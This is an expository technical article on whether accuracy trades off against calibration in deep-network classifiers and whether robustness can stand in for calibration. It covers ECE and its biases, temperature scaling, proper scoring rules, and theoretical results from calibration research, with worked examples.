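# Accuracy, robustness and calibration in deep networks: whether accuracy costs calibration, and whether robustness can stand in for it

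## What calibration, accuracy and robustness measure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of object or scans into healthy and diseased. Classifiers built on deep neural networks usually attach a probability to each answer, and calibration is how well those probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In an example from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), if a diagnostic system gives 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer, about 100 of them should have it. Meteorologists developed the idea for weather forecasts, and the computer scientist Peter Flach, quoted in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), notes that the subject goes back three-quarters of a century. Interest among deep-learning researchers grew rapidly after *On Calibration of Modern Neural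 Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated.

Someone choosing between two classifiers usually knows how often each is right, and may know how well each handles blurred or altered inputs. Often they also need to know which model's probabilities to trust, because they will act on them. A hospital, for example, might accept the confident diagnoses and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) is built around a choice of this kind, between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. If the more accurate or more robust model reliably had the better probabilities too, there would be little need to measure calibration separately. Accuracy would be a convenient substitute because it is reported for nearly every published model.

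### Confidence and calibration error

A network that distinguishes ten classes ends in ten raw scores, or logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it takes no account of confidence. Calibration asks that, among all the answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be right:

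$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the truth. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

This condition concerns only the probability of the answer given, not the other nine. It is usually called top-label calibration or confidence calibration. A stricter condition would require the whole list of probabilities to be right at once, but according to Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, nobody can feasibly achieve or verify that even with only four or five classes.

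Gupta and Ramdas themselves use "top-label" for something in between, where the confidence has to be right separately for each predicted class. Suppose a clinic tells half its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, in both cases with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right for 20% of those who receive it and the second is always right. Overall 60% of the diagnoses are correct, so the system is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either diagnosis. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder case of this in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average accuracy looked right, but it was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another.

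A calibrated model can also be useless. On a set of pictures that is half dogs and half cats, a model that outputs 0.5 every time is calibrated, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, works out the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

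$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin *m*.

For example, a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 540 right, so its accuracy on those is 0.90 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70 and gets 240 right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.10. Its overall accuracy is 780 out of 1,000, or 0.78. The ECE weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

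Both bins here are overconfident because their confidence exceeds their accuracy. If 320 of the 400 less confident answers had been correct, the second bin would have been underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.70. The ECE would still be 0.07 because the formula takes absolute values, even though the model would now be overconfident on easy cases and underconfident on hard ones. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it and an underconfident one rises above it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may concern very few cases.

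### Temperature scaling

Much of the miscalibration in deep networks is general overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling corrects with a single number. After training, it divides all the logits by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.84. With *T* = 2 they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.63. With *T* = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The first class has the highest probability in every case, so the prediction and the accuracy do not change.

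The practitioner picks *T* by minimising the log-loss (defined further on) on labelled examples held out from training. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls this arguably the most common approach to recalibration, and notes that the fitted temperature is usually above 1 because networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

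A single temperature cannot always correct every confidence level, though. If the 1,000 predictions above came from a two-class task, a temperature of about 1.34 would lower the 0.95 group to its true 0.90, but it would lower the 0.70 group only to 0.65, still above its true 0.60. A temperature of about 2.1 would correct the second group but lower the first to 0.80, far below its true 0.90. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out and test examples come from the same source, so a temperature fitted on clean photographs is not guaranteed to work on blurred ones.

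Temperature scaling changes a network's ECE without changing its accuracy, which complicates comparisons of accuracy and calibration. A comparison of unscaled models partly measures how overconfident or underconfident training happened to make each one. Minderer and colleagues treat this as a confounder that can hide consistent differences between families of models, so they report results before and after scaling.

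### How the estimate of ECE goes wrong

ECE computed from a finite test set can come out too low or too high.

The ECE is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin and cancel. In the mixed version of the example, with one group overconfident and the other underconfident, putting all predictions in one bin gives an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.86, so the ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.01. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the error. They also showed that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They tested this in practice on VGG16, an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recalibrated the network on 20,000 images and measured its calibration error on 25,000 others. With 15 bins,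 the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Small samples cause the opposite error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model places 25 predictions in a bin, each with confidence 0.8. The number correct will seldom be exactly 20, and on average the bin will show a gap of about 0.06 by chance. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, a surplus in one bin never offsets a shortfall in another, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated such a model with confidences distributed like those of a real ResNet. With 200 examples and 15 bins, it regularly appeared badly calibrated. Using a squared version of ECE, they found that detecting a true error of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above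 10% can be detected reliably.

Adding bins reduces the cancellation but increases the noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias that yield an optimal number of bins.

The noise also depends on accuracy, which matters more for comparing models. If the 25 predictions in the bin have a confidence and a true accuracy of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the chance gap shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.035, because outcomes vary less when predictions are nearly always right. Above 50% accuracy, noise therefore inflates the more accurate model's ECE less. Minderer and colleagues saw this effect in a group of ResNets called BiT, which they tested on ImageNet after temperature scaling. ECE and classification error lay close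 to a straight line, but the line sloped up or down depending on the number of bins, so the same models could support the claim that accuracy helps calibration or the claim that it harms it. Either claim should hold under different bins before anyone relies on it.

The placement of bin edges also affects the measured ECE. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Deep networks are usually confident, and in the ResNet-50 experiment of Gupta and Ramdas nearly 92% of predictions landed in the top bin out of ten, so most of the bins contributed almost nothing. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found them consistently less biased, though equal-width bins remained the common practice. The choice can also matter for language models when they state their confidence as a number, because the stated numbers cluster on a few values.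 *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports differences of up to 0.037 between the two schemes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is more than half the ECE in the example above.

No formula removes the problem entirely. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show this for a squared form of ECE. For any estimator and any model whose probabilities cover an interval around 0.5, there is some distribution of data on which the estimator's average result is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. Such distributions are contrived, with accuracy changing erratically as confidence changes. If accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, estimation is possible, and they propose a method that doesn't use bins. They sort the predictions by confidence, take each one's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the stated probability), multiply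 the errors of neighbours and average the products. Chance errors in neighbouring predictions are unrelated, so they average out, but miscalibration pushes neighbouring errors in the same direction and makes the average positive.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the data and measure how much it helps on the rest. On average, this gives a lower bound on the true calibration error. Their method also splits the total into overconfidence and underconfidence, so it would distinguish the two versions of the 1,000-prediction example that ordinary ECE scores alike. Both methods are recent, and most of the evidence about accuracy and calibration comes from binned estimates.

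### Other measures of calibration

Ordinary ECE covers only the top answer, but a doctor may also care about the second or third most likely disease. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that cover every class. Static calibration error, a class-wise ECE, bins the probabilities for each class separately and averages the results over classes. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

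The choice of measure can change how well calibrated a model appears. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version computed class by class fell only from 0.22 to 0.18. With a thousand classes, however, nearly all the probabilities for any one picture are close to zero, and these tiny values can dominate a class-wise measure. This matters for reading *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 326 image classifiers, because its "calibration error" is the geometric mean of ECE and ACE. Its values, many of them a few thousandths, are not comparable with plain ECE.

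The Brier score and the log-likelihood don't require binning. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The negative log-likelihood, also called log-loss or cross-entropy, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true class, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

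Neither isolates calibration, however. For the original 1,000 predictions, scored on whether each answer was right, the Brier score is 0.1555. Only 0.0055 of that comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The remaining 0.15 is refinement, which reflects how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and perfect recalibration would not change it. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another but worse calibration. Still, *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that most of these metrics rank models similarly across thousands of networks, with the class-wise metrics agreeing least.

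### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness is accuracy that survives a change in the input, and its meaning depends on the change.

Corruption robustness concerns ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. The usual test for image models is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to input changes designed to cause mistakes, which are often too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise the model's loss, then changes the image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), normally the harder test, takes many smaller steps and keeps the image within a set distance of the original.

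Robustness to domain shift measures how well a network handles new images of a different kind from those it was trained on. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of them. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A contain ordinary photographs. Researchers built ImageNet-V2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and they built ImageNet-A by selecting images that were hard for a ResNet-50 to classify.

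Robustness to corruption can be measured as raw robust accuracy, the share of corrupted images a model classifies correctly, or as relative robustness, which divides that share by the model's accuracy on clean images. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A gets 90% of clean images and 63% of corrupted ones right, while model B gets 70% and 56%. A has the higher raw robust accuracy, but B has the higher relative robustness, 0.80 to A's 0.70. Because raw robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by relative robustness, any correlation it has with good calibration may be due entirely to clean accuracy. Relative robustness has the opposite flaw of favoring weak models. A model that guesses at random loses no accuracy on corrupted images, so it scores 1, the same as a model with perfect accuracy on both sets. Tao and colleagues use raw accuracy and Hesse and colleagues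 use relative robustness, so the two surveys could reach different conclusions about robustness without disagreeing about the facts.

In Hesse and colleagues' results, ResNet50 and CLIP-L/14 both classify 76% of ImageNet correctly, so a difference in clean accuracy cannot explain their difference in calibration. CLIP is a model trained on pictures with captions, which classifies by matching an image to the names of the classes. Its relative robustness is higher than ResNet50's on all three measures: 0.32 against 0.03 under attack, 0.76 against 0.51 under corruption, and 1.04 against 0.50 under domain shift. But its calibration error is about five times as large, 0.0110 against 0.0021, so choosing the more robust model would mean choosing the worse calibrated one. The two models also differ in size, training data and method, so this comparison does not show that robustness caused the worse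 calibration, and a single pair cannot establish a general pattern.

### Comparing orderings of models

To look for a pattern across many models, researchers use rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two measures put the same models in the same order. Hesse and colleagues use Spearman's version. It replaces each value with its rank and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

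where $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Tao and colleagues use Kendall's, which goes through every pair of models, subtracts the number of pairs on which the measures disagree from the number on which they agree, and divides by the total.

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can differ on the same data, so a smaller Kendall figure in one survey does not by itself mean a weaker relationship than a larger Spearman figure in another. For example, if two measures rank four models identically except that they swap the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 and Kendall's is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because a low ECE is good, a negative correlation between accuracy and ECE means that the more accurate models are better calibrated.

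Even when robustness or accuracy has a high rank correlation with calibration, it is only a limited proxy for it. It can help someone pick the better calibrated of two models, but it doesn't show whether that model is right 90% or 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, which a hospital needs to know to set a threshold for referring patients. The correlation also depends on the set of models used to compute it, so a relationship among the best thousand networks may vanish when weaker ones are added.

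### What "trade-off" can mean

People who say that accuracy trades off against calibration may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that, among existing models, the more accurate ones happen to be worse calibrated. A rank correlation can test this for a particular collection of networks. The pattern may hold for models from one period but not the next, because successful models from the same period share architecture and training choices that are unrelated to accuracy itself.

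A stronger claim is that a particular change in training raises accuracy and harms calibration. Testing it requires varying that one thing and keeping everything else fixed. Guo and colleagues did so with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. On a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy, so past that setting, using the penalty to improve calibration further meant losing some accuracy. They also trained a similar network on CIFAR-100, and during part of the training its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log-loss on the same test data got worse. Each of these results concerns only one change. Another change might improve both accuracy and calibration, and temperature scaling improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

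The strongest claim is that no model can be both accurate and well calibrated. No number of correlations or training runs can prove this, but one counterexample would refute it. Without conditions the claim is false, because a classifier that is always right with confidence 1 is perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. A version worth arguing about needs a restriction, such as a type of network, a limited amount of data or a particular training objective, and a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict under it.

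## What theory permits

There is no general mathematical trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because the classifier that outputs the true probability of each class for each input is the best on both. These probabilities need not be 0 or 1, since a photograph may be too blurred to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. The classifier is calibrated because, for example, a class it gives a probability of 0.8 occurs 80% of the time. It is also as accurate as possible, because it always picks the most likely class, and no other choice would be right more often. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) make the same observation for two-class problems. They measure accuracy by closeness to the true probabilities, but the result also holds for the share of right answers.

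Nobody knows the true probabilities, but even an imperfect classifier can become calibrated without losing accuracy. We can group the inputs for which it outputs the same list of probabilities, and replace that list with the actual class frequencies in the group. The new classifier is calibrated, and it is at least as accurate as the old one because it predicts the most frequent class in each group. For example, the clinic gave two diagnoses with confidence 0.6, one right 20% of the time and the other always right. If every patient has one disease or the other, the correction switches the first group's diagnosis to disease 2 with confidence 0.8 and raises the second group's confidence to 1. The clinic's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

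Accuracy and calibration can conflict if the type of model is too limited to make this correction. Błasiok and colleagues give a small example with two equally common classes on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally likely, and outside that range the position determines the class. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, so its predicted probability can only change smoothly along the line. The best fit is right 75% of the time, the most any classifier can achieve here. But at position 0.9 it gives the second class a probability of about 0.79 when the true probability is 0.5, and its overall calibration error is about 0.12.

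The only calibrated logistic model for this problem ignores the input and always outputs 0.5, so it is right half the time. Within this family, requiring perfect calibration lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. Adding a processing step that replaces the outputs from the middle stretch with 0.5 and the others with 0 or 1 avoids this loss, since the result is calibrated and still right 75% of the time.

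### Calibration error and refinement

For a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, let *f* be the predicted probability of class 1 and *C* the actual frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive that prediction. The Brier score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

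*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits Sanders (1963) with introducing this split for the Brier score and Bröcker (2009) with extending it to proper scoring rules in general. Refinement is lowest when cases given the same prediction nearly all have the same label, and highest when the predictions leave the label as uncertain as it was without them.

In a task with two equally common classes, one classifier always outputs 0.5. Another is right 90% of the time on each class and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. Temperature scaling with *T* of about 2.1 lowers that confidence to 0.90.

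| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration error (Brier) | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Confidence 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |
| Rescaled to 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The third row has the accuracy of the second and the calibration of the first, so the first two rows don't show that higher accuracy requires worse calibration.

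For the classifier in the second row, calibration error from overconfidence makes up only about 8% of the Brier score. Rescaling lowers the same classifier's log-loss from 0.470 to 0.325, so overconfidence accounts for about 31% of that loss. How serious a model's miscalibration appears can therefore depend on the choice of proper score, even when the predictions are the same.

Berta and colleagues proved a second description of the two parts, which holds for any proper loss and any number of classes. Refinement is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling a model's outputs, and calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling lowers the loss. Recalibration after training can therefore lower the loss, but it can't separate two inputs that received the same output. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this limit as information lost when a model compresses its input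 into a score, and says a calibration test can't detect that loss of information.

A lower total score does not guarantee better calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* points out that combining several models can improve the total while making calibration worse, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose three models each give the right answer 80% of the time with confidence 0.8, and their errors are independent. Each is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Now average their probabilities:

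- In 52% of cases all three agree. The average confidence is 0.8, but the shared answer is right about 98% of the time.
- In the other 48% they split two to one. The average gives the majority answer a confidence of 0.6, but that answer is right 80% of the time.

Averaging the independent models raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% and improves the Brier score to about 0.122, but it also raises ECE from 0 to 0.19. The combined model is underconfident because averaging adds no confidence when the models agree, even though their agreement is stronger evidence than one model's prediction. A single temperature of one third would reduce the ECE to about 0.014. So a change can raise accuracy and harm calibration even when nearly all of the harm is easy to undo.

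According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg argued in 1983 that forecasters should put calibration first and minimize refinement loss subject to that constraint.

### How accuracy limits ECE

Although accuracy does not determine calibration, it does limit how bad the ECE can be. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is also the gap between two shortfalls from 1:

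$$|\text{acc} - \text{conf}| = |(1-\text{conf}) - (1-\text{acc})| \le (1-\text{acc}) + (1-\text{conf})$$

Averaging over the bins, weighted by size, gives

$$\text{ECE} \le \text{error rate} + (1 - \text{average confidence}).$$

If every bin is overconfident, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are all positive, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so ECE is then at most the error rate.

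An overconfident model with 70% accuracy can have an ECE as high as 0.30, but at 95% accuracy the maximum is 0.05. If every model in a group gives all its answers a confidence of 1, each model's ECE equals its error rate. Accuracy and calibration then rank the models identically, even though the confidences carry no information.

Real networks can come close to this extreme. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, note that if a network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly and keeps training on cross-entropy, its ECE on test data converges to its test error. They trained a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. By the end of training, its ECE was near zero on the training images, and its ECE on the test images was close to its test error.

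Some association between accuracy and low ECE therefore follows from arithmetic. A survey of confident, unscaled networks would probably find it even if the more accurate models were no better at estimating their own reliability.

However, the limit is often too loose to explain a result. A network with 76% accuracy that is overconfident in every bin could have an ECE of 0.01 or 0.20. The limit also does little to restrict underconfidence. A model with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of at least 0.20, four times its error rate.

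Temperature scaling removes much of this overconfidence, but measured calibration error can still depend on accuracy because chance inflates measured ECE less when predictions are nearly always right, as the 25-prediction example showed. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) derives the measured error expected from a calibrated predictor as a function of a related loss. After temperature scaling, the models it tested had measured errors close to this prediction. The paper also proves that, of two nearly calibrated models, the one with a sufficiently lower loss has the lower expected measured error. Ranking well-scaled models by measured calibration may therefore largely repeat their ranking by loss.

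### Why trained models are miscalibrated

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, but they can still be miscalibrated because training data are finite and the model class may be unable to represent the necessary correction.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, isolated the effect of finite data. They studied two-class logistic regression with many more examples than parameters, which rules out the common explanation that overconfident networks have enough parameters to memorise their training examples. They assumed that a logistic model generated the labels, so the model family included the true model. The inputs were Gaussian, with *d* independent features, and training used no regularisation (no penalty on large weights). The number of features and the number of examples *n* grew together, with *d*/*n* approaching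 a small constant.

They proved that even here the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so ten times as many examples per feature would cut it to about a tenth. By contrast, in the textbook result, where the number of features stays fixed as the data grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given confidence level.

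The overconfidence comes from small errors in the fitted weights. Write $w_\star$ for the true weights, $\hat w$ for the fitted ones, θ for the angle between them, σ for the S-shaped logistic function and *Z* for a standard Gaussian variable. When the model outputs *p*, the actual probability of class 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert\cos\theta}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right].$$

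If the fitted weights were exact, the fraction would be 1, the second term would be 0 and the expression would equal *p*. Fitting to a finite sample makes the fraction smaller than 1, which moves the actual probability towards 0.5. The angle between the two sets of weights also adds uncertainty that the model does not account for, and averaging over it moves the probability even closer to 0.5.

In simulations with 100 features, the model was overconfident with 400 to 10,000 examples, and the measured curves almost matched the predicted ones. Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression on real photographs, using five classes of CIFAR-10 with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features. It was overconfident there too, although the photographs meet neither the Gaussian assumption nor the assumption that a logistic model produced the labels.

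Whether a fitted model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Any smooth, symmetric curve that bends like the logistic one above 0.5 produces overconfidence at every level. Bai and colleagues built a different kind of curve that made the fitted model underconfident, but in their simulation this happened only for outputs between about 0.50 and 0.51.

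None of this amounts to a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. More data per feature improves accuracy by bringing the fitted weights closer to the true direction, and it also reduces the overconfidence. But Bai and colleagues note that the regularisation strength that gives the best accuracy may differ from the one that gives the best calibration.

A model analysed by Berta and colleagues shows why. A linear classifier separates two equally common classes, whose features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape centred on opposite points. The classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction of its weights. This direction determines a number *a*, which they call the classifier's expertise level, and the error rate is Φ(−*a*/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The classifier's confidence also depends on the length of the weights, measured relative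 to the spread of the data. The classifier is calibrated when this length equals *a*.

With an expertise level of 2, the error rate is about 16%. If the weights have length 4, the classifier gives a typical input from class 1 a probability of 0.98, when the true probability is 0.88. A temperature of 2 halves the length and corrects every predicted probability without changing any predicted class. Berta and colleagues proved that such a rescaling always exists in this setting if the classifier does better than chance. If the classes are unequally common or the clouds are off-centre, the correction also needs an added constant.

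They also showed that, in regularised logistic regression with many features, the regularisation strength that minimises calibration error differs from the one that minimises refinement error. Choosing the strength by total loss is therefore a compromise that minimises neither. Selecting for refinement error instead, then rescaling the outputs, avoids this compromise.

Błasiok and colleagues examined the limits of the model family instead. They assumed that training minimises the loss on the whole population, which rules out overfitting, but that the family might not contain the true model. They asked how much a simple adjustment to a model's outputs could still lower its loss; the largest possible reduction is the post-processing gap. For the squared loss, an adjustment is simple if the amount it adds to an output changes no faster than the output itself.

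They compared this gap with the smooth calibration error, a measure that doesn't use bins. It is the largest average value of $(Y-f)\,\eta(f)$ over functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and never have a slope steeper than 1. It is zero exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated. For any two-class predictor and any distribution of data,

$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \le \text{post-processing gap} \le 2 \times \text{smooth calibration error}.$$

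The classifier that was right 90% of the time with confidence 0.99 has a smooth calibration error of 0.044 and a gap of 0.0081, which lies between the limits of 0.0019 and 0.088. If no simple adjustment can lower a model's loss by more than 0.0001, the model's smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, with the adjustments applied to the logits.

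Even a mediocre model satisfies the theorem's condition if adjusting its outputs cannot improve it. In the example on the line, logistic regression failed because it could not flatten its curve in the middle. A deep network can compute such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that a well-trained network will usually have made it already. They prove a version of this for training that adds a penalty λ for each unit of model complexity. If the model family includes every adjusted model and an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of λ.

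This account also fits the history of image classifiers. Calibration requires that no easy reduction in loss remain on *new* data. A network that memorises a small dataset has no easy reductions left on its training data but still has some on the test data, while a network trained on a huge dataset has much the same loss on both. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as the reason the networks of 2017 were badly calibrated and many later ones were not. Carrell and colleagues found that the difference between training and test error limits the difference between training and test calibration.

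### Why robustness cannot determine calibration

Temperature scaling rules out any fixed relationship between robustness and calibration. It changes a network's confidence but leaves its answer the same on every input, including blurred photographs, cartoons and images altered by an attacker. Accuracy on any fixed set of perturbed images therefore stays the same, and so does relative robustness.

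Changing only the temperature can move the confidence of the classifier with 90% accuracy from almost 0.5 to almost 1. As the confidence rises, the ECE falls from 0.40 to 0 and then rises to 0.10, while every measure of accuracy under perturbation stays the same. The ECE therefore cannot be calculated from robust accuracy alone.

Temperature scaling does not change whether some image within a given distance fools the network, but it can slightly change the accuracy measured under attack. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss, and with three or more classes, temperature can change the gradient's direction. Running the attack separately on the scaled and unscaled networks may therefore produce different images and slightly different accuracies. On any saved set of attacked images, the two networks have the same accuracy.

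*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in CLIP, which was trained further on ImageNet with a method called CaRot. The model's accuracy was 83.1% on ImageNet and averaged 62.6% on five test sets of different kinds of images, including drawings, artworks and unusually hard photographs. Temperature scaling fitted on ImageNet lowered the ECE there from 0.047 to 0.040 but raised the average ECE on the other sets from 0.079 to 0.093. Both accuracies stayed the same, so measuring robustness could not have revealed either change in calibration.

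A classifier that ignores its input is a second counterexample. It never changes its answer, so no noise, blur or attack can reduce its accuracy, and its relative robustness is a perfect 1. On a task with two equally common classes, it is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 0.5, but has an ECE of 0.49 if its confidence is 0.99. *h-calibration* (2025) shows that, with ten classes, a model that assigns each CIFAR-10 class a probability of one tenth satisfies even the strict condition on the whole list of probabilities, although it can't tell any image from another.

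Measuring accuracy would immediately reveal a constant classifier but not a change of temperature, which alters a network's confidence without changing the class it predicts. Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images therefore doesn't show whether a network is calibrated.

Calibration does not imply robustness either. Calibration on clean images depends only on the classifier's outputs for those images. In principle, someone could change a perfectly calibrated classifier's outputs only on altered images that never occur in the clean data, which would ruin its robustness without affecting its clean calibration. A guarantee about calibration under attack has to limit the confidences on the attacked inputs, as work on certified calibration does.

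Robustness can therefore stand in for calibration only if the two happen to go together in the models people build. For instance, a training method might make networks both more stable and less overconfident. That correlation could be strong and useful, but it might not hold under another training method or a different temperature.

### Calibration across several domains

Theory does supply one positive link, from a stronger kind of calibration to robustness. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers classifiers that are calibrated in each of several domains, such as different hospitals. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. With equal numbers from each hospital, the model would look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the same output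 corresponds to a different risk in each hospital, which suggests that the model relies on something local, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Features whose relation to the label varies between domains are called spurious.

Wald and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated in every training domain, each of its outputs corresponds to the same label frequency in all of them. Conversely, if a two-class model has this property, a single remapping of its outputs calibrates it in every domain without increasing its squared error in any.

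Their main theorem concerns new domains. It assumes that:

- there are two classes, with the same proportions in every domain;
- within each class the features are Gaussian, and some have the same distribution everywhere while the spurious ones change their means and covariances between domains;
- the classifier applies an invertible curve, such as the logistic one, to a weighted sum of the features;
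- the number of training domains is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the domains differ enough from one another (a technical condition that almost every set of domains meets);
- the classifier is exactly calibrated in each training domain, with unlimited data.

Under these conditions, the classifier gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is calibrated in all other domains of the same kind. With ten spurious features, this would take at least 21 hospitals.

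The proof relies on the weighted sum having a bell-shaped distribution for each class in each domain. For a given output to imply the same class probability in every domain, the distance between the centres of the two distributions, divided by their variance, must also be the same in every domain. Spurious features change both the distance and the variance from one domain to the next. With enough varied domains, the ratio stays constant only if the weights on those features are all zero.

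The theorem guarantees stability but not accuracy. A classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of class 1 meets all the conditions, since it gives every feature a weight of zero. The theorem also doesn't imply that robust models are calibrated. Temperature scaling can make a model overconfident in every domain, even if the model ignores all spurious features.

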